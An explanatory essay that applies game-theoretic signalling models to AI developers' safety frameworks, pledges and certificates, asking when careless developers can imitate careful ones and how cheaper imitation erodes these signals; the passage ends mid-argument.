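# Safety-washing as signal imitation: when careless AI developers can look like careful ones

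## What safety-washing is and which signals AI developers send

Safety-washing means leading outsiders to believe that an AI developer or product is safer than it is, or that safety is a higher priority than it is. The term is modeled on greenwashing, in which companies present themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. Safety-washing is possible because outsiders cannot see how long a developer's staff test a model before release, what they do when a test goes badly, or whether anyone has the power to stop a launch. A hospital buying a chatbot, an official drafting a rule and an engineer weighing a job offer have to judge how careful a developer is from what it publishes, signs and displays.

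Signalling theory, a branch of game theory used in economics and biology, can describe this situation. The developer is the *sender*, and its *type* is the fact hidden from outsiders. In the simplest models, a developer is either careful, meaning its conduct keeps risk low, or careless, meaning it does not. A *signal* is an observable act from which outsiders infer the type, and a *receiver* is anyone who acts on the signal, such as a customer, regulator, investor, employee or voter. Two types are too few to describe real companies, which can be strict about biological weapons and lax about fraud, but they are enough to ask whether a careless developer can send the same signal as a careful one.

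*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) was an early application of the theory to AI developers' claims of good intent. Rosenstock counts as a signal any visible output that others can use to form beliefs about a company, including what it conspicuously fails to do, so companies cannot choose which of their acts outsiders interpret. On this account, a declaration of good intentions, however it is worded, signals good intentions only if the companies that make it behave better than those that do not. Rosenstock illustrates the difference with two animals. Thomson's gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which a slow gazelle can hardly do. Some harmless frogs, by contrast, have the bright colours of poisonous ones, and their success makes the colours a less reliable warning.

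Rosenstock also cautions against looking for bad motives. The people who draft a company's ethical principles may be sincere, yet the principles may still be useless for predicting what the company will do if nothing inside the company or in its market holds it to them. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements of AI companies. Its contribution is to shift the question from whether a statement is sincere to whether it correlates with the conduct it describes.

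### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Jay Westerveld, a New York environmentalist, coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to save the environment. Reuse saved the hotels laundry costs, and many of them did little else to reduce waste. Scholars still disagree about what greenwashing is. Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions from 332 journal articles and found that 72% mention some form of deceptiveness and 39% a gap between communication and practice, but only 11% mention intent. They propose a definition that leaves out intent, in which organisations greenwash when they portray themselves as greener than they are by giving out false, vague, irrelevant or selective information.

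There is good reason to leave intent out of the definition of safety-washing too, because a buyer who trusts a careless developer runs the same risk whether or not the developer meant to mislead.

The term reached many AI safety researchers through LessWrong, an online forum. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) opens with a butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements featuring it, though Scholl warned that the source was hostile to the company. Scholl expected the same thing to happen in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, as it attracted more money and attention. One company had already described its plan to train models to use every software interface in the world as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl argued that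 people would notice such cases more easily if they had a word for them. A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018.

In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) shifted the emphasis to companies and gave a definition close to the one used here. Vaintrob suggested that a company might safety-wash by choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient, by using "safety" to mean other qualities that the public likes, or by setting up a safety team, featuring it in the press and giving it little power. Among the harms Vaintrob listed, the most important for signalling is that a company has less reason to do safety work if it can win approval without it.

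A reader replying to the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Beware safety washing* agreed that marketing will always cost less than the real thing, but saw an important difference from greenwashing. Outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody has a comparable way to establish that an AI company is going about safety wrongly, because people disagree on the right way.

Later accusations reflect that disagreement. After the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece based on the views of the Delft safety researcher Roel Dobbe, accused governments and companies of attending to speculative future dangers while documented harms went unchecked. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar complaint about Anthropic in the institute's *AI company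 Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, criticizing a "veneer of safety" in the company's marketing and too much concern with catastrophes compared with the everyday errors of chatbots. Vaintrob had worried about nearly the opposite, that companies would talk about unbiased and inoffensive models instead of dangerous ones. An accusation of safety-washing therefore means little unless the accuser specifies which risk is being neglected.

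### Other uses of the word

Researchers also use the term for two problems that have less to do with a company's reputation. One is relabelling capability research as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models' safety, measure anything apart from general ability. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary ability tests into a single capabilities score for each model. The score came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most across models, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then computed how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their ranking on capabilities.

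Many safety benchmarks ranked models in nearly the same order as their general capabilities did. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, 81% for TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 79% for MT-Bench, which scores how well answers match human preferences. Capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. Other safety benchmarks gave quite different results. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, the correlation was −67%, so more capable models tended to do worse.

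A developer can thus raise its ETHICS score by training a larger model, without doing any extra safety work, and announce the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues mostly show that developers could do this, not that they have, although they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias benchmark as a safety metric when the benchmark's designers had included that part only as a comparison. A score with such a high correlation is poor evidence of how careful the developer was, though the property it measures can still be valuable. It is good for a model to avoid misconceptions, for example, whatever the reason it does so.

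The other use of the term concerns models that look safe only on tests. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies it to the systematic overestimation of language models' safety by current evaluation methods. The paper describes five mechanisms behind the overestimate and proposes an index for auditing them. The developer need not be misleading anyone and may be as mistaken as its customers. In most signalling models the sender knows its own type, so the simplest ones don't cover a company that honestly believes a flattering test result. An honest mistake leaves customers no better protected, though, and the signalling problem returns whenever a company offers test results as proof of its care.

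### Misleading without lying

Safety-washing does not require a false statement. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. In the entry's example of deception that does not meet this definition, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Some philosophers would still call this a lie, but it is more usually called paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression".

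A safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true. For example, a developer might publish three statements: it tests every new model for help with biological weapons, a committee reviews the results, and the chief executive considers the committee's advice before release. All three could be true of a company where the testing takes an afternoon, the committee meets after the launch date has been announced, and the chief executive has never changed a decision in response to its advice. A reader could wrongly conclude from these statements that the company would hold back a dangerous model.

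Rosenstock explains that conversational norms lead listeners to assume a cooperative speaker has told them what matters, so a company can mislead them by reporting a good result on one metric and omitting a bad result on a related one. Rosenstock notes that this is so common in business that people rarely classify it as deception.

Some signals are not statements. The Stanford entry discusses someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer. If wearing the uniform is not making a statement, the wearer is not lying. Much the same is true of a safety badge on a product page. Checking a company's documents sentence by sentence will therefore miss much safety-washing. Detecting safety-washing requires comparing what receivers come to believe with what the company does, but outsiders can usually observe only the beliefs.

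### The signals and who reads them

The *safety framework* is the most detailed signal that developers send. In it, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its readers are mostly specialists, whose verdicts reach everyone else in condensed form. For instance, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has an independent panel that grades companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July grades to a general audience: a C+ for Anthropic, a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. An investor or voter who learns only the grade is relying on the panel's ability to tell whether a company is as careful as its documents suggest.

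Watchdog groups also read frameworks, to catch companies breaking their commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports one group's allegation that OpenAI violated state law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model. OpenAI rejected the claim.

By publishing a framework, a developer may hope to persuade regulators that stricter rules are unnecessary and to attract staff who care about safety. It may also gain influence over the standard by which others judge it, if its account of AI safety becomes the best known. This would follow if De, Lima and Zou (2026) are right, in *What is Safety?*, to treat companies' public language about safety as a source of authority. They warn other researchers against lending legitimacy to corporate framings.

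A *signed pledge* is a shorter public promise, often made jointly by several companies at a government's invitation. Its main readers are ministers and journalists. The signatory hopes to look responsible, stay involved in policy discussions and perhaps delay legislation. Because every company signs the same text, a signature can at most distinguish those that signed from those that did not. If every large developer signs, it cannot help readers tell the careful ones from the careless ones.

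Business customers more often ask for a *management-system certificate*. An outside certifier issues one after checking that a company has procedures for managing AI risk, such as assigned responsibilities, records and regular reviews. The certificate applies to the company's procedures, not to any particular model. It is mainly for procurement departments, compliance lawyers and insurers, who need a document for their records. The developer hopes it will help win contracts that it would otherwise lose or win more slowly.

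Certification has sometimes failed badly in other industries. The AlgoSoc piece describes the Peanut Corporation of America, which operated under a certification system while its chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until they tested negative. Nine people died of salmonella poisoning. The case shows that a certified company can cheat, but not how often this happens.

A *product badge* is narrower, since the certifier checks only one product against a standard and then lets the seller display a mark. This suits buyers who have a few minutes to compare products and no way to test them. The seller hopes the badge will bring a sale or a higher price. The badge is too small to show what the standard requires, so a buyer who does not look up the standard may easily assume the product meets requirements the certifier never checked.

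In an *outside evaluation*, people who do not work for the developer test a model or examine the company's practices, and they or the developer report what they found. Regulators, researchers and large customers are the most likely readers. The developer hopes to gain credibility that its own account would lack. Unlike with a framework or pledge, the developer does not write the conclusions, but it may still control how much access the evaluators get, how long they have and which findings they can publish. Rosenstock also points to the risk that developers may "launder" signals through academic or government channels, whether cleverly or by accident. Receivers then give a commercial message the trust they normally give to researchers and officials.

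## When a signal separates the two types

Whether a framework, pledge or certificate reveals anything about a developer depends on what a careless developer would have to give up to get the same thing. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out this condition for employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring, and so go by the applicant's education.

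In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much. Education makes nobody better at the job. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will get no education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones will get y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2. Employers then find that the educated workers are the more productive ones, which confirms the beliefs they started with.

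Spence used the word *signal* only for characteristics that people can change, and called the fixed ones *indices*. A developer can choose to publish a framework, but it cannot undo an accident it had last year, so its accident record is an index.

### The model with AI developers

In the version of the game for AI developers, chance, which game theorists call "nature", first makes a developer careful with probability p and careless otherwise. The developer knows its own type and either publishes a safety framework or stays silent. Receivers see this choice but not the developer's type. They use Bayes' rule, which weighs how often developers of each type make that choice, to form a belief μ, the probability that this developer is careful. They then reward it according to that belief, with contracts, investment, job applications or lighter regulation. The reward is L + Δμ, where L is the basic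 reward a developer gets if receivers are certain it is careless, and Δ is the prize, the extra it gets if they are certain it is careful.

Publishing costs a careful developer c and a careless one k. In a *separating equilibrium*, every careful developer publishes and no careless one does, so receivers can read the type off the signal. This is stable only if neither type would gain by switching. A careful developer that went silent would save c and lose Δ, so c must be no larger than Δ. A careless developer that published would gain Δ and pay k, so k must be no smaller than Δ. The separating condition is therefore

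c ≤ Δ ≤ k.

Suppose a developer gets 100 if receivers are certain it is careful and 40 if they are certain it is careless, so Δ = 60. Three in ten developers are careful. Publishing a framework costs a careful developer 10, because it already has the testers and review process the framework describes. It costs a careless developer 80, because it would have to hire staff, run the tests and delay some launches.

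Staying silent gives either developer 40. Publishing gives a careful developer 100 − 10 = 90 and a careless one 100 − 80 = 20. The careful developer therefore does better by publishing and the careless one by staying silent, and the condition holds, since 10 ≤ 60 ≤ 80. The figure of 80 assumes that a company cannot publish the document without doing the work. If it can, publishing costs a careless company something closer to a lawyer's fee.

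The condition does not depend on the share of careful developers, but that share affects who benefits. Without frameworks, receivers would have to treat all developers alike, and each would get 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58. With signalling, careful developers get 90 and careless ones get 40. The average falls to 55 because three in ten developers now spend 10 on frameworks. These figures leave out what receivers gain by choosing better.

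Spence meant his job-market model for senders who are numerous and enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. The leading AI developers are few and release models often, so a developer caught bluffing may suffer losses at its next launch, and k should include that expected loss. A second difference from the job market makes safety signals less reliable. Employers eventually learn how productive their workers are and correct their beliefs, but mistaken beliefs about safety can last much longer, because a hospital may use a careless developer's chatbot for years without an accident while a careful developer has one through bad luck.

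### Single crossing

Spence assumed that signalling is less costly for more productive workers, and he called this assumption critical. If the cost were the same for everyone, all workers would face the same choice and make it the same way. Economists call the general form of this assumption *single crossing*.

Suppose a framework of strictness s costs a careful developer 10s and a careless one 80s, so the framework in the example has s = 1. For each additional unit of strictness, a careful developer needs 10 more in reward to be as well off as before, and a careless one needs 80 more. On a graph of reward against strictness, we can draw lines joining the combinations that a developer finds equally good. A careless developer's line is always steeper than a careful one's, so the two can cross only once, a property called single crossing. Kreps and Sobel (1994) show in their survey *Signalling*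 that when this property holds, careful developers never choose a weaker signal than careless ones in equilibrium.

Separating the types requires a signal of suitable strength as well as single crossing. With these costs, a framework separates them if its strictness is between 0.75 and 6. Careless developers would copy anything weaker because it would cost them less than the prize of 60, and careful developers would not adopt anything stricter because it would cost them more than that. If the market offered only a template of strictness 0.5 and an audit of strictness 7, no signal would separate the types, even though both would cost careless developers eight times what they cost careful ones. Spence makes the same point with an example in which education comes only in lumps of one and three units.

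Single crossing, the condition that a signal costs the careful type less than the careless type, can easily fail among AI developers. A company that intends to keep a promise to delay risky launches expects to lose money by it, while a company that intends to break the promise loses nothing until someone notices. If nobody is likely to notice, the promise costs the careful company more than the careless one, however detailed its wording.

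### Why several equilibria can coexist

A developer compares the reward for publishing with the reward for staying silent, so receivers' beliefs about silent developers matter as much as their beliefs about those that publish. In the separating equilibrium, silence is worth only 40 because all silent developers are careless. If half the careful developers were too small to write a framework, a silent developer would be careful with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.7), or about 0.18, and silence would be worth about 51. The gain from persuading receivers would then fall from 60 to about 49.

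The example also has a *pooling equilibrium*, in which both types do the same thing. Neither publishes, and each gets 58. Since no framework has ever appeared, receivers can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe about a developer that publishes one. If they would think such a developer no more likely than average to be careful, publishing would waste money, so nobody would do it and no evidence would appear to correct the belief. The same happens if they would put the probability that the developer is careful anywhere up to about 0.47, where a careful developer would just recover its publishing cost of 10.

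Developers can also pool on publishing, so that both types publish. Spence describes equilibria in which every worker gets an education because employers assume that anyone without one is unproductive. Education then becomes one of the "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". This cannot happen with the costs in the example, because publishing would cost a careless developer 80 and bring it only 58. It would do better to stay silent, even if silence revealed that it was careless. Both types would publish only if copying were much cheaper.

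Reading a framework also takes time. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course notes *Lecture 3*, describes a model by the economist Tommaso Denti in which receivers must spend effort to observe a signal. If all senders behaved alike, receivers would have no reason to look, and senders who were only trying to impress them would stop signalling. So either receivers do not look at all, or at least some of the weaker senders do not send the signal. As looking takes less effort, the share of weaker senders who do not send it shrinks towards zero.

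Strictness adds more equilibria, because receivers could insist on any level from 0.75 to 6 and would find their beliefs confirmed. Spence pointed out that a higher standard uses up more resources without sorting people any better. A careful developer keeps 90 at strictness 1 but only 50 at strictness 5, though receivers learn the same thing in both cases. At strictness 5, every developer gets less than the 58 it would get if frameworks did not exist, but a careful developer would drop to 40 if it alone stopped publishing.

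### What the intuitive criterion rules out

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, traced this abundance of equilibria to the wide range of beliefs that receivers may hold about unexpected signals. Their *intuitive criterion* narrows that range for signals that nobody sends in a given equilibrium. If sending such a signal would leave one type worse off than in the equilibrium, however favourably receivers responded, receivers should assume that any sender is of the other type. The equilibrium fails if that assumption would make the other type want to send the signal.

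The equilibrium in which everyone stays silent fails in this way. A careless developer gets 58 there and could get at most 20 by publishing. Receivers should therefore conclude that a developer that publishes is careful, and a careful developer that expects this will publish and get 90. The criterion also rules out needlessly strict frameworks. A careless developer would not gain from copying a framework of strictness 0.76, so receivers have no reason to require a strictness of 5. The surviving equilibrium uses the least strict framework that separates the types, which has a strictness of 0.75 and subtracts 7.5 from a careful developer's payoff.

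Wolitzky's notes give the same result for Spence's game, but only when there are two types. With three, the argument fails because a middling type that tries to distinguish itself from the worst cannot be sure receivers will take it for the best. Theorists have stronger criteria for such cases. Real developers differ by degrees, so the two-type result applies to them only loosely.

Kreps and Sobel also report a more basic objection. The criterion is used to argue that an equilibrium will not last, yet it compares each type's prospects with what that type gets in that same equilibrium. This matters if copying costs 50 instead of 80. When everyone is silent, a careless developer gets 58 and would get at most 50 by publishing. Receivers therefore conclude that only careful developers would publish, and careful developers start publishing. Silence is then worth only 40, so careless developers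 publish too, which makes the receivers' conclusion false.

The selected equilibrium can also seem wasteful. If 99% of developers were careful, each would get 99.4 with no signalling. Under the criterion, careful developers would still give up 7.5 to distinguish themselves from the remaining 1%, leaving them with 92.5. Kreps and Sobel find pooling more reasonable in such cases.

Other researchers study which equilibria players reach by trial and error. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, studied learning algorithms that adjust their strategies a little at a time. They proved that two standard families of algorithm will settle on a separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it and it is *strict*, meaning that every player would lose by changing any part of their strategy. The equilibrium in the example is strict,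 since a careful developer would lose 50 by going silent and a careless one would lose 20 by publishing.

In the experiments, all four algorithms reliably found a strict separating equilibrium when it was the only equilibrium. When the only equilibrium involved partial pooling, in which one type sometimes copies the other, three of the four failed to settle on it. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because companies do not learn over thousands of identical rounds. But it suggests that separation can last without anyone working out the theory.

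### A Bayesian test for any signal

Outsiders can assess a signal without knowing which equilibrium they are in. Bayes' rule gives

odds of careful after the signal = odds before × (share of careful developers that send it ÷ share of careless developers that send it).

A signal is evidence of care only if careful developers send it more often than careless ones do. Its expense matters only if it affects how often each type sends the signal.

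If three in ten developers are careful, receivers start with a 0.30 probability that any given developer is careful. If 90% of careful developers and 5% of careless ones publish a framework, a developer that publishes is careful with probability 0.89. If 60% of careless developers publish, that probability falls to 0.39, not much higher than the initial 0.30. If 90% of both types publish, receivers learn nothing from a framework. If careless developers published more often than careful ones, perhaps because they had more reason to worry about their image, a framework would be evidence that a developer was careless.

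Receivers can learn more from the absence of a framework than from its presence. If 90% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones publish a framework, a developer that does not publish one has only about a 0.10 probability of being careful. Receivers lose this source of information once every developer has a framework.

A signal that fails the test can still do some good. Spence notes that if education raises productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone will invest in it and it may no longer distinguish anyone. Similarly, careless developers will adopt a safety practice that pays for itself by preventing embarrassing failures. Their products become safer, but customers can't tell from the practice which developers are careful in other respects.

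In practice, outsiders do not know the two shares because they cannot tell which developers are careful. They need other evidence of conduct, such as inspections or later accidents, to compare developers that sent the signal with those that did not.

### Honest signals can be cheap

People often assume that a credible signal must be a burden to the honest sender. The idea comes largely from biology. *Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975) proposed that the traits animals look for in a mate are handicaps to survival, which test the quality of the animal that carries them. The peacock's tail became the standard example of this *handicap principle*. In 1990, Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to vindicate Zahavi. Kreps and Sobel describe it as virtually identical to Spence's model, with a continuous range of types.

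Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that an honest signal need not be costly to send, contrary to the handicap principle. In their simplest model, an animal of quality q can send any signal up to q without harm, but dies if it sends one above q. Every animal therefore signals its true quality, because exaggerating would kill it, and no animal is harmed.

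The same is true of developers. The table uses the same rewards as the example and varies only the costs. A developer that stays silent gets 40.

| Cost to careful | Cost to careless | Careful gets, if believed | Careless gets, if believed | Does it separate the types? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 90 | 20 | Yes |
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| −5 (it pays for itself) | 80 | 105 | 20 | Yes |
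| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | No, careless developers copy it |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | No, nobody sends it |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | No, careless developers copy it |

Receivers need to know how much a careless company would have had to spend to look equally careful. A developer that stresses its own safety spending is therefore giving them the wrong figure.

According to Lachmann and colleagues, honest signals can be low-cost only if costs rise steeply for senders that exaggerate, which is not always the case. If a begging chick attracts predators whether or not it is hungry, for example, honest begging has to be costly. They predict low-cost signals where the two sides' interests agree or where receivers can check the claim, and costly ones elsewhere. They illustrate this with the sparrow and the peacock. A male sparrow's dark throat patch shows how well he fights and costs almost nothing to grow,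 but other sparrows can test him by starting a fight, and they punish bluffers. A peahen cannot check a peacock's genes in this way, because their quality shows only later in the survival of his offspring, which also depends partly on chance.

On this account, much of what outsiders want to know about AI developers is more like the peacock's genes than the sparrow's strength, because carelessness also shows late and partly by chance. But anyone with access can check some of it, such as whether a company ran a particular test before a launch. Inspection and punishment could keep statements about these matters honest even when they are easy to make, and a legal fine for a false one would count towards k.

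Relying on punishment can hurt honest signallers. When other birds misread a patch, an honest sparrow is punished for their mistake, and a careful developer would be punished in the same way if a watchdog wrongly accused it of breaking its framework. But Lachmann and colleagues note that if a signal is kept honest by being hard to produce, senders will keep finding easier ways to produce it. Senders have no such control over a penalty that receivers impose.

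In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to a broad class of models that includes Grafen's. They proved that an honest signal can have any cost in equilibrium, and can even benefit the sender regardless of how receivers respond. They think biologists misread Grafen's model, in which honesty depends on how costs differ between strong and weak animals, not on how high the costs are. They recommend abandoning the handicap principle.

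The claim also has fairly good laboratory support. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had 196 students in Budapest play a signalling game for money. A computer secretly assigned each sender high or low quality. The sender chose one of two symbols, and a receiver decided whether to give the sender a resource worth 1,200 forints. Receivers earned money by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing the others. In some versions of the game, the stronger symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the weaker one, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more. The resource's value lay between these two extra costs, as the separating condition requires.

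Senders in those versions chose the symbol that matched their quality 71% of the time. The rate was 56% when the stronger symbol cost both types 1,500 forints more, and 49% when the two symbols cost the same. Honesty did not differ significantly with the price high-quality senders paid for the stronger symbol. It was 60% when they paid 100 forints, 57% when they paid nothing, and 59% when they received 100 forints.

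Even under the right conditions, separation was far from complete. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders were using the weaker symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders were using the stronger one. Receivers made the right decision just 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If students with clear instructions and immediate feedback do no better, we should not take the theory's sharp predictions literally for companies and their customers.

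### Cheap talk

The sparrow's patch carries a much larger penalty for a bluffer than for an honest bird. *Cheap talk* carries no penalty for anyone, whatever they claim. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in a 1982 model, which Kreps and Sobel summarise. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses an action. Both want a higher action when the number is higher, but they never agree on how high. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number falls in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more intervals there can be. There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the message.

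Developers and receivers have too little common interest for free statements to separate the two types, since both types want receivers to think them careful. If one free statement earned more trust than another, every developer would make it. All the statements that developers actually make must therefore leave receivers with the same belief, the 0.3 they began with. The intuitive criterion does not help either, because it relies on some signals being too expensive for one type to send.

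Talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. If a developer tells a hospital that its chatbot miscalculates drug doses, the developer probably wants the hospital to stop using it for that purpose, because the developer would share the blame for an overdose. The hospital can therefore reasonably believe the warning, but it has no such reason to believe the developer's statement that safety is its first priority.

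## What happens as imitation gets cheaper

In the worked example, a safety framework separates careful developers from careless ones because copying it would cost a careless developer 80, more than the prize of 60. That cost can fall if a consultant sells a template, a rival publishes a framework to copy from, or a language model writes the text in an afternoon. The other figures stay the same. Receivers pay 100 to a developer they are certain is careful and 40 to one they are certain is careless, three in ten developers are careful, and publishing costs a careful developer 10.

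### Three regimes

Only careful developers publish while the imitation cost k is at least 60. Below 60, careless developers start publishing too. Suppose k is 25. If receivers took every publisher to be careful, a careless developer would get 100 − 25 = 75 by publishing and 40 by staying silent, so it would publish. But if all careless developers published, a publisher would be careful with probability 0.3 and would get 58 before subtracting k. A careless publisher would then be left with 58 − 25 = 33, less than the 40 it would get by staying silent. In the stable outcome, just enough careless developers publish that another would gain nothing by publishing.

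Every silent developer is then careless, so silence pays 40. Publishing pays a careless developer 40 + Δμ − k, where μ is the receivers' belief that a publisher is careful. The two are equal when

μ = k/Δ.

With k = 25 and Δ = 60, the belief is about 0.42. By Bayes' rule, this belief is correct when 60% of careless developers publish. Out of 100 developers, 30 careful and 42 careless ones then publish, so 30 of the 72 that publish, or about 42%, are careful.

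Partial pooling ends when k falls to 0.3 × 60 = 18. At that point every careless developer publishes, and receivers' belief that a publisher is careful has fallen to the initial 0.3. Below 18, both types still publish, so receivers learn nothing from a framework.

| Imitation cost (k) | Careless developers that publish | Belief that a publisher is careful | Careful developer gets | Careless developer gets |
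|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 0% | 1.00 | 90 | 40 |
| 45 | 14% | 0.75 | 75 | 40 |
| 25 | 60% | 0.42 | 55 | 40 |
| 18 | 100% | 0.30 | 48 | 40 |
| 15 | 100% | 0.30 | 48 | 43 |

Under the formula k/Δ, a larger prize weakens a signal just as cheaper copying does. If k stayed at 80 while the prize grew from 60 to 160, receivers would go from certainty that a publisher is careful to a belief of 0.5, even though writing a framework had become no easier. Within partial pooling, this belief also does not depend on how many developers are careful. If the careful share rose from 30% to 40% with k at 25 and the prize at 60, publishing would become more attractive to careless developers, and the share of them that publish would rise from 60% to 93%. Receivers would still put the probability that a publisher is careful at 0.42.

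Careful developers bear the whole loss at first. As the imitation cost k falls from 60 to 18, a careful developer gets 1 less for each drop of 1, while careless developers still get 40 because they spend whatever they gain from copying on the copying itself. Careless developers' total spending on imitation rises from an average of 4.5 per developer in the market at k = 45 to 12.6 at k = 18, because many more of them copy.

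Once k is below 28, a careful developer would be better off if frameworks did not exist. Without them it would get 58, but at k = 15 it gets 48 because it spends 10 on a framework that no longer distinguishes it from other developers. If it alone stopped publishing, receivers would assume it was careless and it would get only 40. An equilibrium in which nobody publishes still exists, but developers can reach it only if receivers stop treating silence as a bad sign.

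Careless companies that are otherwise identical can make different choices because, in practice, their costs of copying differ. Those with the lowest costs will copy. If these costs were spread evenly between 0 and 50, the 53% of careless developers with costs below about 27 would publish. Observers' belief that a publisher is careful would then be about 0.45, which is the highest cost among the companies that copy divided by the prize.

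Biologists call a similar mixture of honest and dishonest signallers a *hybrid equilibrium*. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) simulates a game in which a needy or healthy child may signal to a parent, who then decides whether to give it a resource. When the signal's cost is too low for complete honesty, all needy children and some healthy ones send it, and parents respond only part of the time. Across 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the game, this partly honest signalling evolved considerably more often than complete honesty did in versions with a higher signal cost. It became rarer as the cost approached zero, where the hybrid equilibrium is close to one with no communication.

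Populations near the hybrid equilibrium circle around it without settling. Exaggeration makes parents stop responding, so exaggerating no longer helps, and the signal becomes worth heeding again. Learning algorithms similarly had trouble settling on partial pooling. If developers and their customers behave in the same way, k/Δ may be closer to a long-run average than to the belief at any one time. Számadó and colleagues also describe some evidence from people, a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which partly informative communication developed between players with conflicting interests.

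### Escalation

So far the framework's strictness has been fixed, but careful developers might respond to imitation by adopting a stricter framework. Suppose each unit of strictness costs careful developers 10 and careless developers k. Keeping careless developers out then requires a strictness of at least 60/k, which would cost a careful developer at least 600/k.

When k falls from 80 to 25, the required strictness rises from 0.75 to 2.4. A careful developer then spends 24 instead of 7.5 and keeps 76, well above the 55 it gets under partial pooling. At k = 15, it needs a strictness of 4 and keeps 60. At k = 12, it needs 5 and keeps 50, which is less than the 58 it would get without any signals. At k = 10, where strictness costs both types the same, a careful developer would have to spend the entire prize to show that it is careful.

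A careful developer spends a fraction of the prize equal to its own cost per unit divided by the careless developer's. Cheaper documents therefore do harm only if the careless developer's cost falls by a larger proportion than the careful developer's. If the careful developer's cost per unit fell from 10 to 5 and the careless developer's from 80 to 40, the required strictness would double and the careful developer would still pay 7.5.

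Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, found a similar escalation in a model of early careers. Workers show their ability through what they produce, and they can buy AI output that employers cannot tell from their own. In the paper's main equilibrium, employers still learn how able everyone is. But when less able workers buy AI output, more able ones must submit more. The most able buy nothing and work harder than they did before AI, unless AI output is very cheap. Workers who buy it put in less of the effort that builds skill.

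Whether this hurts workers depends on whether their output is useful. In education, where essays aren't valued for their own sake, no worker gains from access to AI. As the price of AI approaches zero, even the most able workers get no more than the least able. If the output is valuable in itself, workers are better off with sufficiently cheap AI than without AI. For AI developers, the comparable question is whether the extra strictness means more tests that find dangerous faults or only longer descriptions of the same tests.

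Escalation also works only while a stronger claim is available. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik analysed senders who suffer a loss when they misrepresent themselves, and found that claims become inflated and some senders pool on the highest messages, however large that loss is. A developer that already has the top grade on a scale, or already claims to follow the strictest available standard, has no stronger claim to make when others copy it.

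A market may not adopt a stricter signal even where one exists. In a second set of simulations, Kane and Zollman gave the child two signals: one that was hard to send and could support complete honesty, and an easier one that could not. Populations evolved to use the easier signal partly honestly far more often than they evolved to use the harder one honestly. This is only suggestive, because companies can plan in ways that evolving populations cannot. Still, a company that wanted to introduce a demanding new audit would need customers who already understood what passing it meant.

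### When faking a promise costs less than keeping it

Everything above assumes that the signal costs a careful developer less than a careless one. That may not be true of a promise to hold back dangerous models. For example, keeping the promise could cost a careful developer 20 in delayed launches, while faking it could cost a careless one 5 in drafting and publicity.

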